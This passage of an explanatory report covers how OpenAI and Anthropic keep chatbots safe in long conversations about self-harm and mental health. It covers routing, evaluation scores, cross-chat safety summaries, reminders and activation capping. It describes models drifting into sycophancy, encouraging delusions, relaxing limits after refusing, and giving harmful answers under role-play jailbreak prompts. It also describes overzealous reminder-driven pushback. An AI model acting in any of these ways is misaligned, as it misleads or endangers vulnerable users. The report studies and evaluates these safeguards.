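Users of GPT-4o noticed the switching and objected that ChatGPT was replacing their chosen model without telling them. Turley acknowledged "strong reactions" and replied that the switches were temporary and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. He presented the system as an extension of the existing practice of sending hard problems to reasoning models.

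His reply answered only part of the objection. A user who does not suspect a switch has no reason to ask about one, and a sudden change of tone after a painful disclosure could feel like a rejection. Showing a notice would be more honest, but someone in distress might learn from it that the software had classed their message as a problem, and anyone testing the safeguards would see exactly what triggers them. OpenAI could reduce this conflict by making the default model safe enough that a switch is rarely necessary.

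When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said that the model's ordinary router learns from signals such as when users switch models manually and which replies they prefer. A safety router trained on the same signals could learn to avoid switches that users dislike, including those that protect them. OpenAI has not said that its safety router is trained this way.

### How later models performed

The improvement over August 2025 has probably lasted, but OpenAI's later models have not improved steadily on it. The first declines came within six weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that GPT-5.1 Instant, the faster of two new models, did slightly worse than the October model on the company's hard tests for mental health and emotional reliance. It still beat the August model on every test. Early measurements from live use found no change for self-harm,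 but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI said it might route messages to safer models if later measurements showed a problem.

OpenAI also explained that these hard tests usually consist of very long conversations containing bad replies from earlier models. The new model has to continue the conversation as if it had written those replies itself, which is a demanding check on whether it can break away from a bad pattern. But because the user's earlier messages are fixed, the test cannot show whether a safer reply at the start would have changed the course of the conversation.

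By April 2026 OpenAI was also reporting results from multi-turn evaluations in which a realistic but adversarial simulated user adapts to each reply, and a judge checks every reply instead of only the last. The table shows the percentage of the chatbot's replies that complied with OpenAI's policies, taken from the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). "Thinking" models reason at length, and "Instant" models reason little or not at all. In the table, "mental health" means signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

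| Published | Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3 | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 93.7 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8 | 97.6 | 84.2 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | 100.0 | 99.2 | 97.6 |
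| May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.4 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9 | 96.3 | 91.3 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4 | 98.7 | 81.6 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6 | 96.5 | 83.9 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.1 | 98.8 | 85.2 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1 | 98.9 | 96.7 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 96.1 | 90.1 |
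| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.7 | 96.5 | 91.1 |

Mental health scores improved sharply after GPT-5.1 and then stayed high. Self-harm scores rose and fell, and the share of replies in self-harm conversations that broke policy increased from 2.3 percent with GPT-5.4 Thinking to 6.3 percent with GPT-5.5. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi saw no improvement in that model's scores and noted that the tests only measure whether a reply broke policy.

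The clearest setback came in August 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. The June update to GPT-5.5 Instant had cut violations in self-harm conversations from 14.8 to 3.3 percent, but GPT-5.6 Sol violated policy in 9.9 percent of replies. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but still released the model. It reported that trials with live users had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, and said it would investigate why the two results differed.

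OpenAI had reason to give weight to the live trials, because its simulated users press much harder than most people do, and its tests with them leave out the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. But the live trials are also weak evidence of safety. When it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI had warned that such measurements have wide margins of error, because bad replies are very rare and the trials are fairly small. The trials could therefore miss a real increase. For the minority of users who behave like the simulated ones, the threefold rise is the more relevant result.

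Scores from different months are hard to compare. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 92.4 percent on self-harm in May and 81.6 percent in August under the same name, and the original GPT-5.5 Instant fell from 91.3 to 83.9 percent. OpenAI warns that its tests, graders and policies change over time, and that older models' scores come from their latest versions. These shifts of 7 to 11 points are larger than many of the gaps between models, so only comparisons within one month's results are reasonably safe. The October 2025 model appears in none of the three sets of results, so the evidence that its gains lasted is indirect. GPT-5.1 Instant beat the August 2025 model on the older tests, and in May 2026 every later Instant model scored well above GPT-5.1 Instant on self-harm.

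The scores also give little support to the idea that sending a sensitive message to a reasoning model is always safer. GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than GPT-5.1 Instant on self-harm but worse on the other two subjects, and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored below GPT-5.2 Instant on all three. OpenAI published the two sets of scores 11 days apart and may have changed the test in between, so small differences mean little, but a consistent advantage for reasoning models should still have been visible.

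These results also cannot confirm that OpenAI has fixed the decline in long conversations, because each score is an average over all the chatbot's replies. A model that failed in 10 percent of replies throughout would get the same score as one that never failed in the first half of each conversation but failed in 20 percent of replies in the second half. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the failure rate at each turn.

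OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three multi-turn tests. On self-harm, however, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol had done worse than the model before it, so Astra may have improved on it without matching the June level. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which followed later that month, showed no statistically significant change from their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

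Outside researchers have found that protection also varies by condition. In *One Year Later...The Harms Persist, But So Do We!*, Schoene, Canca and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models on 16 conditions from the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, using four kinds of adversarial prompt. Safeguards held reliably only for suicide and self-harm. For other conditions, including eating disorders, substance use disorder and major depression, failure rates were as high as 100 percent. The prompts were deliberate attacks, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. But the pattern matches what Common Sense Media's testers found in ChatGPT after the October update, and it would be expected if developers focus their training on the dangers they measure.

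OpenAI has also begun testing with conversations in which a risk of self-harm or violence is clear only when the messages are read together. Astra improved significantly on these tests, both on its own and when OpenAI gave it safety information gathered from other conversations.

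## Safety summaries: carrying warning signs from one chat to the next

A model cannot act on a warning sign that is missing from its context, however well OpenAI trains it. A request in a new chat can therefore look ordinary even if it would be alarming alongside what the same person wrote the day before.

Suppose that on Monday someone tells ChatGPT that they are a burden to their family and do not expect to be here next month. The chatbot responds well and gives a hotline number. On Tuesday the same person opens a new chat and asks for help with warm letters to several relatives and a list of who should have which belongings. It would be reasonable for a model with only Tuesday's messages to write the letters, since people ask for such things when they move abroad or put their affairs in order. But the letters look like goodbyes if the model also has Monday's messages. A good reply would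 then hold off on drafting them, ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide, and urge them to contact someone who can help that day.

On 14 May 2026 OpenAI announced a measure for such cases called safety summaries. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short, factual notes about earlier events that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. So far the work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not eating disorders, where outside researchers have found safeguards much less reliable.

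OpenAI could instead have copied Monday's whole chat into Tuesday's context. A note exposes less private material. It can also leave out the chatbot's earlier replies, since seeing them may lead a model to repeat its mistakes. But Tuesday's reply then depends on whether the note's few sentences describe Monday's chat correctly.

### When to write, use and discard a note

Psychiatrists and psychologists, including specialists in forensic psychology and suicide prevention, advised OpenAI on when the system should write a note, how much earlier context matters and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI has not published the resulting rules.

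A strict rule for when to write a note would miss people who only hint that they are at risk, but loosening it would produce notes about bereavement, song lyrics and essays on *Hamlet*. Setting a classifier's threshold involves the same trade-off.

The wording of a note matters as much as its length. With a note like "The user said on Monday that they did not expect to be here next month", the model can judge the remark for itself. "The user is suicidal" is shorter, but it turns the remark into a diagnosis and leaves out any detail that might suggest otherwise, for example that the user was writing dialogue for a play. OpenAI insists that notes be factual, which suggests that it wants the first kind, though it has not published an example.

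Some crises pass within days and others return after months. With a short time limit on safety summaries, the chatbot could lose a warning it still needs, while with a long one it could treat someone who has recovered as if they were still in danger. OpenAI has not disclosed its limit.

ChatGPT is supposed to use a note only when it is relevant, but the system can't determine that from the new chat alone. In the example, nothing in Tuesday's request suggests a serious concern, so a filter that looked only at that chat would never retrieve the note. Some part of the system has to compare the request with the note, and OpenAI has not explained which part does this or how often.

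The chat model then has to use the note only as far as it is relevant to the request. An unrelated request, such as one for a soup recipe, should still get a normal answer. When an earlier warning sign changes the meaning of a request, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer. This training builds on OpenAI's safe completion method.

### What OpenAI measured

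OpenAI tested the May updates on difficult conversations written to resemble high-risk situations, and counted how often the model gave the intended safe response. Within one long chat, the rate of safe responses improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. Across several chats, on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, it improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others.

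Only the results across chats are direct evidence of how well the notes work. In a single long chat, the earlier messages are normally still in the context, so the model can connect them without a note. The improvement in single chats probably came mostly or entirely from the changes to OpenAI's policies and the model's training in the same updates. Even across chats, OpenAI did not separate the effect of the notes from the effect of training the model to use earlier warnings.

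All four figures are relative gains, and OpenAI again did not publish the rates behind them. A 50 percent gain could be a rise in the success rate from 40 to 60 percent, which would cut failures by a third and leave the model failing in four conversations out of ten. It could also be a rise from 60 to 90 percent, which would cut failures by three quarters and leave the model failing in one conversation out of ten.

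The percentages limit how high each starting rate could have been, because no model can give safe replies more than 100 percent of the time. A model that improved by 50 percent must have started at 66.7 percent or lower. The table applies the same arithmetic to each result, assuming that OpenAI was comparing shares of safe replies, which is the natural reading.

| Test | Reported gain | Highest possible starting rate | Lowest possible failure rate before |
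|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, one long chat | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Harm to others, one long chat | 16% | 86.2% | 13.8% |
| Self-harm, across chats | 39% | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| Harm to others, across chats | 52% | 65.8% | 34.2% |

Before the updates, ChatGPT failed at least a third of OpenAI's hard self-harm tests within one long chat, and at least 28 percent of those spanning several chats. These tests are far harder than ordinary use, but the results show that the weakness OpenAI described in August 2025 was still substantial in the spring of 2026.

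OpenAI's other scores for the same model cannot serve as the missing baseline. Nine days before the announcement, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.5 Instant avoided forbidden content in 87.8 percent of challenging self-harm conversations based on real use. From there, even a perfect score would be only a 13.9 percent gain, so the tests across chats must have been harder or the standard for a safe reply stricter, and probably both. A model could draft the letters in the example without producing forbidden content and still miss the warning signs in the conversation.

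A larger percentage gain also does not necessarily mean a larger improvement. If the model had started at 80 percent on harm to others within one chat, a 16 percent gain would have taken it to about 93 percent and removed almost two thirds of its failures. That would be a better result than a 50 percent gain from 40 to 60 percent. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published figures whether the updates helped more with self-harm or with violence.

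### Wrong notes and false suspicion

OpenAI also scored the notes themselves, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality across more than 4,000 evaluations. It called them "generally accurate", which is a fair description of the average but doesn't show how serious the errors were. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, a mean of 4.34 could come from about two thirds of the notes scoring 4 and the rest 5, which would suggest small errors, or from about five sixths scoring 5 and the rest 1. OpenAI did not publish the distribution or say whether people or a model did the grading.

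A note might contain a serious error, such as attributing a friend's crisis to the user or presenting a suicide attempt from ten years ago as recent. Users can object to a mistaken reply because they see it, but they can't see a mistaken note, which could affect several later chats before it expires.

A note can also make a situation sound safer than it was, for instance by recording that the person felt better at the end of the chat. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), a study of ordinary chatbot memory, shows why that might be dangerous. Remembered personal details can weaken a model's caution by making a harmful request look legitimate. A memory that someone works in a pharmacy, for example, might make a worrying question about medicines look professional. The researchers' remedy includes reminding the model to consider whether its memories are making it less cautious. ChatGPT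 may have to weigh a safety summary against such ordinary memories in the same context, and OpenAI has not reported how well it does so.

The scores also cannot show how many people the system wrongly suspects, because that depends on how often it writes notes in everyday use. For example, if one chat in 1,000 contains a real warning sign, and the system writes a note for 90 percent of those chats and 0.5 percent of the others, it would write 900 justified notes and about 5,000 unjustified ones in a million chats. About 85 percent of the notes would be about people who had given no real warning. The relevance score would rule this out if OpenAI had evaluated a random sample of notes from live chats. If it evaluated notes from conversations designed to be dangerous, the score is of almost no use for estimating false alarms. In either case, a score for existing notes does not cover chats in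 which the system should have written a note but didn't.

Whether an old disclosure should count against a harmless-looking new chat is disputed. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations about mental health, used instructions for flagging risk that came close to ruling it out. Past suicidal thoughts could help to interpret something worrying in the current session, but a flag was "likely unjustified" if the current session did not justify it by itself. Under that rule, the request for letters on Tuesday would probably pass without a flag, although safety summaries are meant to catch such requests.

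The disagreement is smaller if the chatbot's response is mild. Flagging someone's conversation as a suicide risk based on last week's messages is a serious step, whereas asking how they are before helping with a letter does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. The case for the notes is therefore stronger when they lead the chatbot to ask a question than when they lead it to refuse. OpenAI's results do not separate these two kinds of response.

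OpenAI found that in everyday chats, replies were of broadly similar quality with and without safety summaries, and users had no meaningful preference. This is reassuring about the typical user, but it doesn't show how the summaries affect users the system has misjudged, because they would be too rare to change the average.

### What users can see and control

Safety summaries are separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it, delete it or turn memory off, and that parents can manage some of these settings on a linked teenager's account. None of these controls stops ChatGPT from using earlier chats for safety in rare, high-risk situations. ChatGPT sometimes lists the sources behind a personalised reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete, so users cannot rely on it to find out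 whether a safety summary affected the reply.

OpenAI's announcement and help pages describe no way to view, correct or delete a safety summary. There is a good reason not to let users turn the summaries off, because the people they are meant to protect could do so when they most need protection. Letting users read their summaries is also risky, because it would show anyone testing the system what triggers it. But that is a weaker reason to stop someone from correcting a false statement about their own mental health.

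Critics had already made similar complaints about ChatGPT's ordinary memory. In May 2025 Willison objected that its new way of drawing on past chats took away the control he had when he could browse and delete its notes. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and described the process that creates them as opaque. These researchers had entries to analyse, but OpenAI has published no safety summaries.

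Deleting the original chat may not remove the safety summary either. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company erases deleted chats within 30 days unless it has to keep them longer for security or legal reasons. It has not explained whether this also erases safety summaries based on those chats. Deleting a chat may not erase ordinary saved memories from it, because ChatGPT stores them separately.

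The version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) dated four days after the announcement states that users may have legal rights to see, correct and delete their personal data, depending on where they live. Those rights might cover safety summaries, but to use them, a person would first have to suspect that a summary existed. The policy also states that OpenAI does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. A summary that only repeats what someone wrote is easier to reconcile with that promise than one that labels the person as suicidal.

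The notes can still apply in temporary chats, which stay out of a user's history. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* states that even with personalisation off, ChatGPT may use limited information from earlier conversations for safety. OpenAI may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days. The page does not specify whether something disclosed in a temporary chat can produce a note for later chats. If so, temporary chats are less private than many users would expect, but otherwise the notes would not protect anyone who confides only in temporary chats.

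People with several accounts pose a similar problem. When OpenAI bans someone for violence, it may also ban that person's other accounts, so it has some way of linking them. But it has not indicated that safety summaries carry over between accounts, and warning signs from a teenager's first account might be missing from a second. If a family shares one account, a note about one sibling could change the replies another receives or, if the chatbot mentioned it, reveal something told in confidence.

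*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a guide for people working in the field, notes that people expect privacy when they disclose suicidal thoughts, partly because of the stigma, but that preventing suicide often requires sharing what they said. The guide treats how much to share as an open question. OpenAI has not yet said who besides the chat model receives its safety summaries, whether its staff can read them, or whether a summary can prompt a human review or an alert to a parent.

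OpenAI has been more explicit with business customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes a system, still in preview that August, that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests from companies that build on OpenAI's models. It gives OpenAI a limited signal about the type of activity without letting staff read the content, and customers can investigate alerts and appeal decisions. The system addresses misuse, not distress, but it shows that OpenAI can design a check that works across conversations, restricts access and provides a way to correct mistakes.

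These questions will affect more people if OpenAI extends the approach. In May, it said it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it had improved how its cybersecurity safeguards handle context from several conversations and was applying stricter limits to accounts it assessed as higher risk.

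## Anthropic's reminders, recovery tests and activation capping

While OpenAI's safety summaries work across chats, Anthropic tried to keep a model's instructions effective within one long chat, most simply by repeating them.

### Repeating the instructions

In its October 2025 system prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic stated that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". It explained that it might add reminders, under a special label, to the end of the user's message. Claude was to follow them where relevant and otherwise continue as normal. Without this explanation, the model might have mistaken the reminders for the user's own words.

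In a chat of 50,000 tokens, the system prompt is about 50,000 tokens back, but a reminder might be only 500 tokens back. If instructions faded at the rate Xiang measured for ordinary prompts (α = 0.6), the reminder would have about 16 times as much influence as the same words in the system prompt. This is only an illustration, since Xiang did not test safety rules or texts this long.

There is also evidence that a model's behaviour follows the latest message closely. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's internal state had moved from its usual state as a helpful assistant. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on this scale, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers conclude that a model's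 position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. But the latest message usually also reveals what the whole conversation is about, so some of its apparent effect may come from earlier messages.

Users could read the reminder because it appeared in the reasoning that Claude displays before some replies. Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes several passages instructing Claude not to open a reply by praising the user's idea, to examine theories critically, and to give honest feedback even if it was unwelcome. Claude was also to look for signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality, and to avoid reinforcing such beliefs. The October system prompts contain that last instruction in almost the same words, so part of the reminder placed an existing rule closer to the next reply. None of the quoted passages concerns suicide or crisis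 referrals.

Fitzgerald argues that the reminder turned Claude from a collaborator into a hostile critic mid-conversation. He quotes a user whose long chats all turned into discussions of how annoying the reminders were. He says that length alone triggered the reminder, so Claude treated someone who had spent an afternoon working on a theory with the same suspicion as someone losing touch with reality. Anthropic had told Claude to ignore irrelevant reminders, but the complaints suggest that it often failed to.

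His article is a polemic, and its claim of psychological harm rests on his own experience and a few user reports. This evidence cannot show how common the reaction was or whether the reminder protected anyone. A comparison of long conversations with and without the reminder would help, but Anthropic has not published one.

Fitzgerald wants safeguards to work invisibly, preferably through training. Users would then not see instructions to check them for mental illness, but they would still notice the change of tone. Hiding a safeguard can also reduce trust, as OpenAI found with routing.

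Anthropic has since rewritten its system prompts several times. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published prompts for Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Under the new prompt, once Claude has refused to reproduce a song lyric, it must keep refusing narrower or reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic wrote this rule for copyright, but it addresses a weakness that also affects safety, since models often refuse a request, then comply when the user persists. Anthropic also added an instruction for Claude not to become increasingly submissive when a user is abusive.

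Anthropic also removed rules meant to discourage dependence on Claude, according to an automated summary that Willison published. Under those rules, Claude was not supposed to thank people for reaching out, invite them to keep talking or repeat that it was willing to talk. Anthropic may have decided that Claude's training made the rules unnecessary, but the change alone doesn't show that.

Willison's comparison does not settle whether Anthropic still uses the long-conversation reminder. When he asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, it described rules that are not in the published prompt and attributed them to separate blocks of instructions. A model's description of its own context can be wrong, but Willison concluded that Anthropic leaves important parts of the prompt unpublished.

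### Testing whether a model can recover

In December 2025 Anthropic published test results for its newest models on conversations about suicide and self-harm. It ran the tests without a system prompt to see how the models would behave on their own. The largest model was Opus 4.5, which had replaced Opus 4.1, and the smallest was Haiku 4.5.

The simplest test used single invented messages. A multi-turn evaluation checked, among other things, whether a model asked clarifying questions and offered sources of help without being overbearing. For the hardest test, which used prefilled conversations, Anthropic asked the newer models to continue real chats that people had shared through Claude's feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, and some of those replies were bad. The table gives the percentage of appropriate responses and includes a similar test for sycophancy,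 the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, single messages with clear risk | 97.2 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| Self-harm, multi-turn | 56 | 86 | 78 | Not given |
| Self-harm, prefilled | 36 | 91 | 73 | Not given |
| Sycophancy, prefilled | Not given | 10 | 16.5 | 37 |

The models refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests on the same subject, such as questions about research on suicide prevention, so their high scores on single messages did not come from refusing everything.

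The lower multi-turn scores could have arisen without the kind of decline that OpenAI admitted to. Opus 4.5 failed on 1.4 percent of single messages. If it failed at the same rate on every reply, 14 percent of conversations would contain a failure after about 11 replies, which would match its multi-turn score. The same calculation gives about 19 replies for Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for Opus 4.1. Anthropic did not disclose how long its test conversations were, and it also judged them by broader standards. The scores therefore show that single-message tests miss many failures, but not that the models got worse from one reply to the next.

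A prefilled conversation is a harder test because the model starts from someone else's mistakes. A model that goes wrong in 5 percent of conversations and never recovers would score 95 percent on a test that starts with the first message, but zero on one that starts just after the mistake. As in OpenAI's hard tests, the model reads the earlier replies as its own. Anthropic compares changing direction to steering a ship that is already moving.

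Opus 4.5 nevertheless scored higher on the prefilled test than on the multi-turn one. The two tests used different conversations, so the scores don't show that it recovers from mistakes more easily than it avoids them. Comparing models on the same test is safer, and there the failure rate fell from 64 percent with Opus 4.1 to 9 percent with Opus 4.5. As in OpenAI's tests, selection may have exaggerated the improvement if some of the bad conversations came from Opus 4.1.

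The models were much worse at recovering from sycophancy, with Opus 4.5 doing so in only 10 percent of the prefilled conversations. But when another Claude model played the user for dozens of exchanges, the three newer models scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. Opus 4.5 therefore seems to be better at avoiding sycophancy than at stopping once it has begun.

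Anthropic attributes the low recovery rates to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which probably explains its 37 percent recovery rate. Testers sometimes found the pushback excessive, and Anthropic then reduced it in Opus 4.5. The complaints about the reminder probably came from the same trade-off. Someone who has been encouraged for a hundred messages may feel betrayed by the first criticism, even if it is correct.

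The 10 percent figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic did not select these conversations for bad replies, so some may have contained little for the model to correct. Recovery may also be easier when the danger is obvious. Opus 4.5 became more protective in the test by Nicholls and colleagues, so it may handle severe delusions well but still miss ordinary flattery, such as repeated praise for a weak business plan.

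### What the later system cards report

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on testing, with each major model. The multi-turn self-harm scores in these cards have varied widely. *Section 8*, part of an unofficial summary of the April 2026 card, gives 94 percent for a model called Mythos Preview and 64 percent for Opus 4.6. It attributes the improvement to updated graders that checked for crisis referrals and for concerns about the role the AI was taking on, so readers can't tell how much the model itself improved.

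In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm. It said that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer website, had largely dealt with the problem.

The clearest evidence about the system prompt comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users. In the multi-turn test, Anthropic's experts write a description of a user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. The table gives the percentage of conversations that passed, with Anthropic's margins of error in brackets.

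| Model | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai, with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60 (±14) | 94 (±7) |
| Opus 5 | 69 (±9) | 90 (±9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63 (±10) | 90 (±6) |
| Fable 5 | 58 (±14) | 100 |
| Mythos 5 | 54 (±14) | Not available there |

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failures from 40 percent of conversations to 6 percent, so instructions at the top of the context can still work well over several turns, even if their influence fades. The result doesn't show whether they would still work after 400 messages, because Anthropic again did not say how long the conversations were.

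It also matters for products that other companies build on Claude through its API, the interface their software uses to send requests to the model. Those products do not receive the claude.ai system prompt. Anthropic requires companies that serve minors to add safeguards, but how well these work depends partly on what each company writes.

The margins of error are wide because the test is small. If they are standard 95 percent margins, Fable 5.1's scores come from about 50 conversations, and its 6 percent failure rate on claude.ai means about three failures. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, yet their scores without a system prompt differ by 4 points. Adding the system prompt improves scores by far more than this variation, but the ranking of the models is not reliable.

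All the September scores without a system prompt are far below the 86 percent that Opus 4.5 scored in December, but the gap may only reflect a stricter test. Anthropic warns that updates to its evaluations change older models' scores. On single messages posing a potential risk, Fable 5.1 scored 99.3 percent, in line with the models of 2025.

Anthropic's reviewers found a weakness that matters in long conversations. Across the subjects they tested, Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic wrote that these patterns were not pervasive and that the system prompt partly corrected them. In conversations about self-harm, the reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than Mythos 5 to ask directly about suicidal thoughts and less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm whose value clinicians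 dispute.

The three measures for suicide and self-harm in the September card do not include the prefilled test. The multi-turn test cannot replace it, because a model that usually starts well rarely has to recover. The 91 percent from December is therefore weak evidence about current models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi noted that some safeguard test scores had slipped but was not worried, because most remained very high. He suspected that in many of the supposed failures the model was right and the grading rules were wrong.

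### A direction for the assistant persona

Lu and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic researchers, tried to change what happens inside a model while it writes, whereas reminders and system prompts change the text it reads.

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in space and have found that some directions in that space correspond to recognisable traits. For example, moving the point back and forth along one direction can make the model more or less flattering. Lu and colleagues looked for the direction that separates a model's normal behaviour as an assistant from its behaviour when it plays someone else.

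The researchers used three open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 characters, ranging from consultants and analysts to ghosts and oracles. Each character had five different instructions and 240 questions, which produced 1,200 answers per character. A judge model checked whether the model had taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the answers that qualified. They did the same for the ordinary assistant, using neutral instructions or none.

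The assistant axis is the average activation for the ordinary assistant minus the average for the fully played characters. If each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (8, 9) for the assistant and (2, 1) for the characters, the difference would be (6, 8). Dividing this by its length, 10, gives a direction *v* of (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying an activation's numbers by the matching numbers in *v* and adding the results gives its projection, which measures how assistant-like it is. The projection is 12 for the average assistant activation and 2 for the average character activation.

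Lu and colleagues also looked for the main way the characters differed from one another, without defining it in terms of the assistant. They found a similar direction in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters towards one end and evaluators and consultants towards the other. The ordinary assistant was very close to the extreme of the evaluators and consultants' end.

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the models along it. Pushing them away from the assistant end made them more likely to claim a human name and life story or speak in a mystical style. Pushing them towards it significantly reduced harmful answers to prompts that asked them to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. The models usually engaged with the question but steered it towards something harmless.

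### Which conversations cause drift

The team then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 rounds, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their normal assistant behaviour when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three tested models did this with all three simulated users.

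The model drifted when users made emotional disclosures, demanded that it reflect on its own workings or describe what it felt like to be an AI, or asked it to write in a particular literary voice. Practical questions, technical explanations and edits to a text kept it near the assistant end. In one conversation, Qwen had been playing a criminal until a run of ordinary questions brought it back near the assistant end. It then refused the next harmful request in about half of the repeated attempts.

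This finding is more relevant to a distressed teenager than the decline Salmani and Lewis measured under a hostile user, because nobody in the therapy-like conversations was trying to defeat a safeguard. But the conversations were short, and the models followed the latest message closely, so the drift may depend more on the topic of a conversation than on its length. A short chat about grief might cause much more drift than 400 messages about essays.

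Drift also does not always lead to harm. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play various characters and then asked it harmful questions. Its answers were more often harmful when it started further from the assistant end, but the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. Near the assistant end, it very rarely gave harmful answers. Playing an angel or a demon moved the model about equally far from the assistant end, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

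### Setting a floor

Activation capping prevents the projection from falling below a chosen floor. If *h* is the model's activation, *v* the assistant axis scaled to length 1, and τ the floor, the method replaces *h* with

h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here *h·v* is the projection. In the two-number example, suppose the floor is 12 and the model's activation has drifted to (9, 2). Its projection is 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 7, and subtracting the floor gives 7 − 12 = −5. The smaller of −5 and 0 is −5, so the formula adds 5 times *v*, or (3, 4). The new activation is (12, 6), and its projection is 12. An activation of (10, 10) has a projection of 14, which is 2 above the floor. The smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so the formula leaves that activation unchanged.

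The correction moves the activation only along the assistant axis, so at that layer it doesn't change information the model stores at right angles to the axis, such as the subject of the conversation. The correction depends on how far the model has drifted, whereas Anthropic's reminder apparently depended on how long the user had been talking.

Lu and colleagues had to apply the floor at several neighbouring layers to get a useful effect. They used 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the later half of each model. The best floor was at the 25th percentile of the projections they collected, close to the average for ordinary assistant replies. A floor that high probably also slightly adjusts many harmless replies, so its side effects matter.

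The main test used 1,100 prompts, each combining a role-playing instruction with a harmful question. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent. Without capping, such prompts succeeded between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of the time across the three models. A 60 percent cut from those rates would still leave about 26 to 35 percent succeeding.

The researchers found no overall loss in performance on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They included emotional intelligence because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's softer skills. Some settings slightly improved scores. But the researchers chose the best settings partly from results on these same tests, so performance on new tasks might be a little worse. The tests also did not cover fiction or role play, which often require a model to leave the assistant persona. Capped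 Qwen would still play a character, but capping of this kind might suit a homework helper better than a service such as Character.AI.

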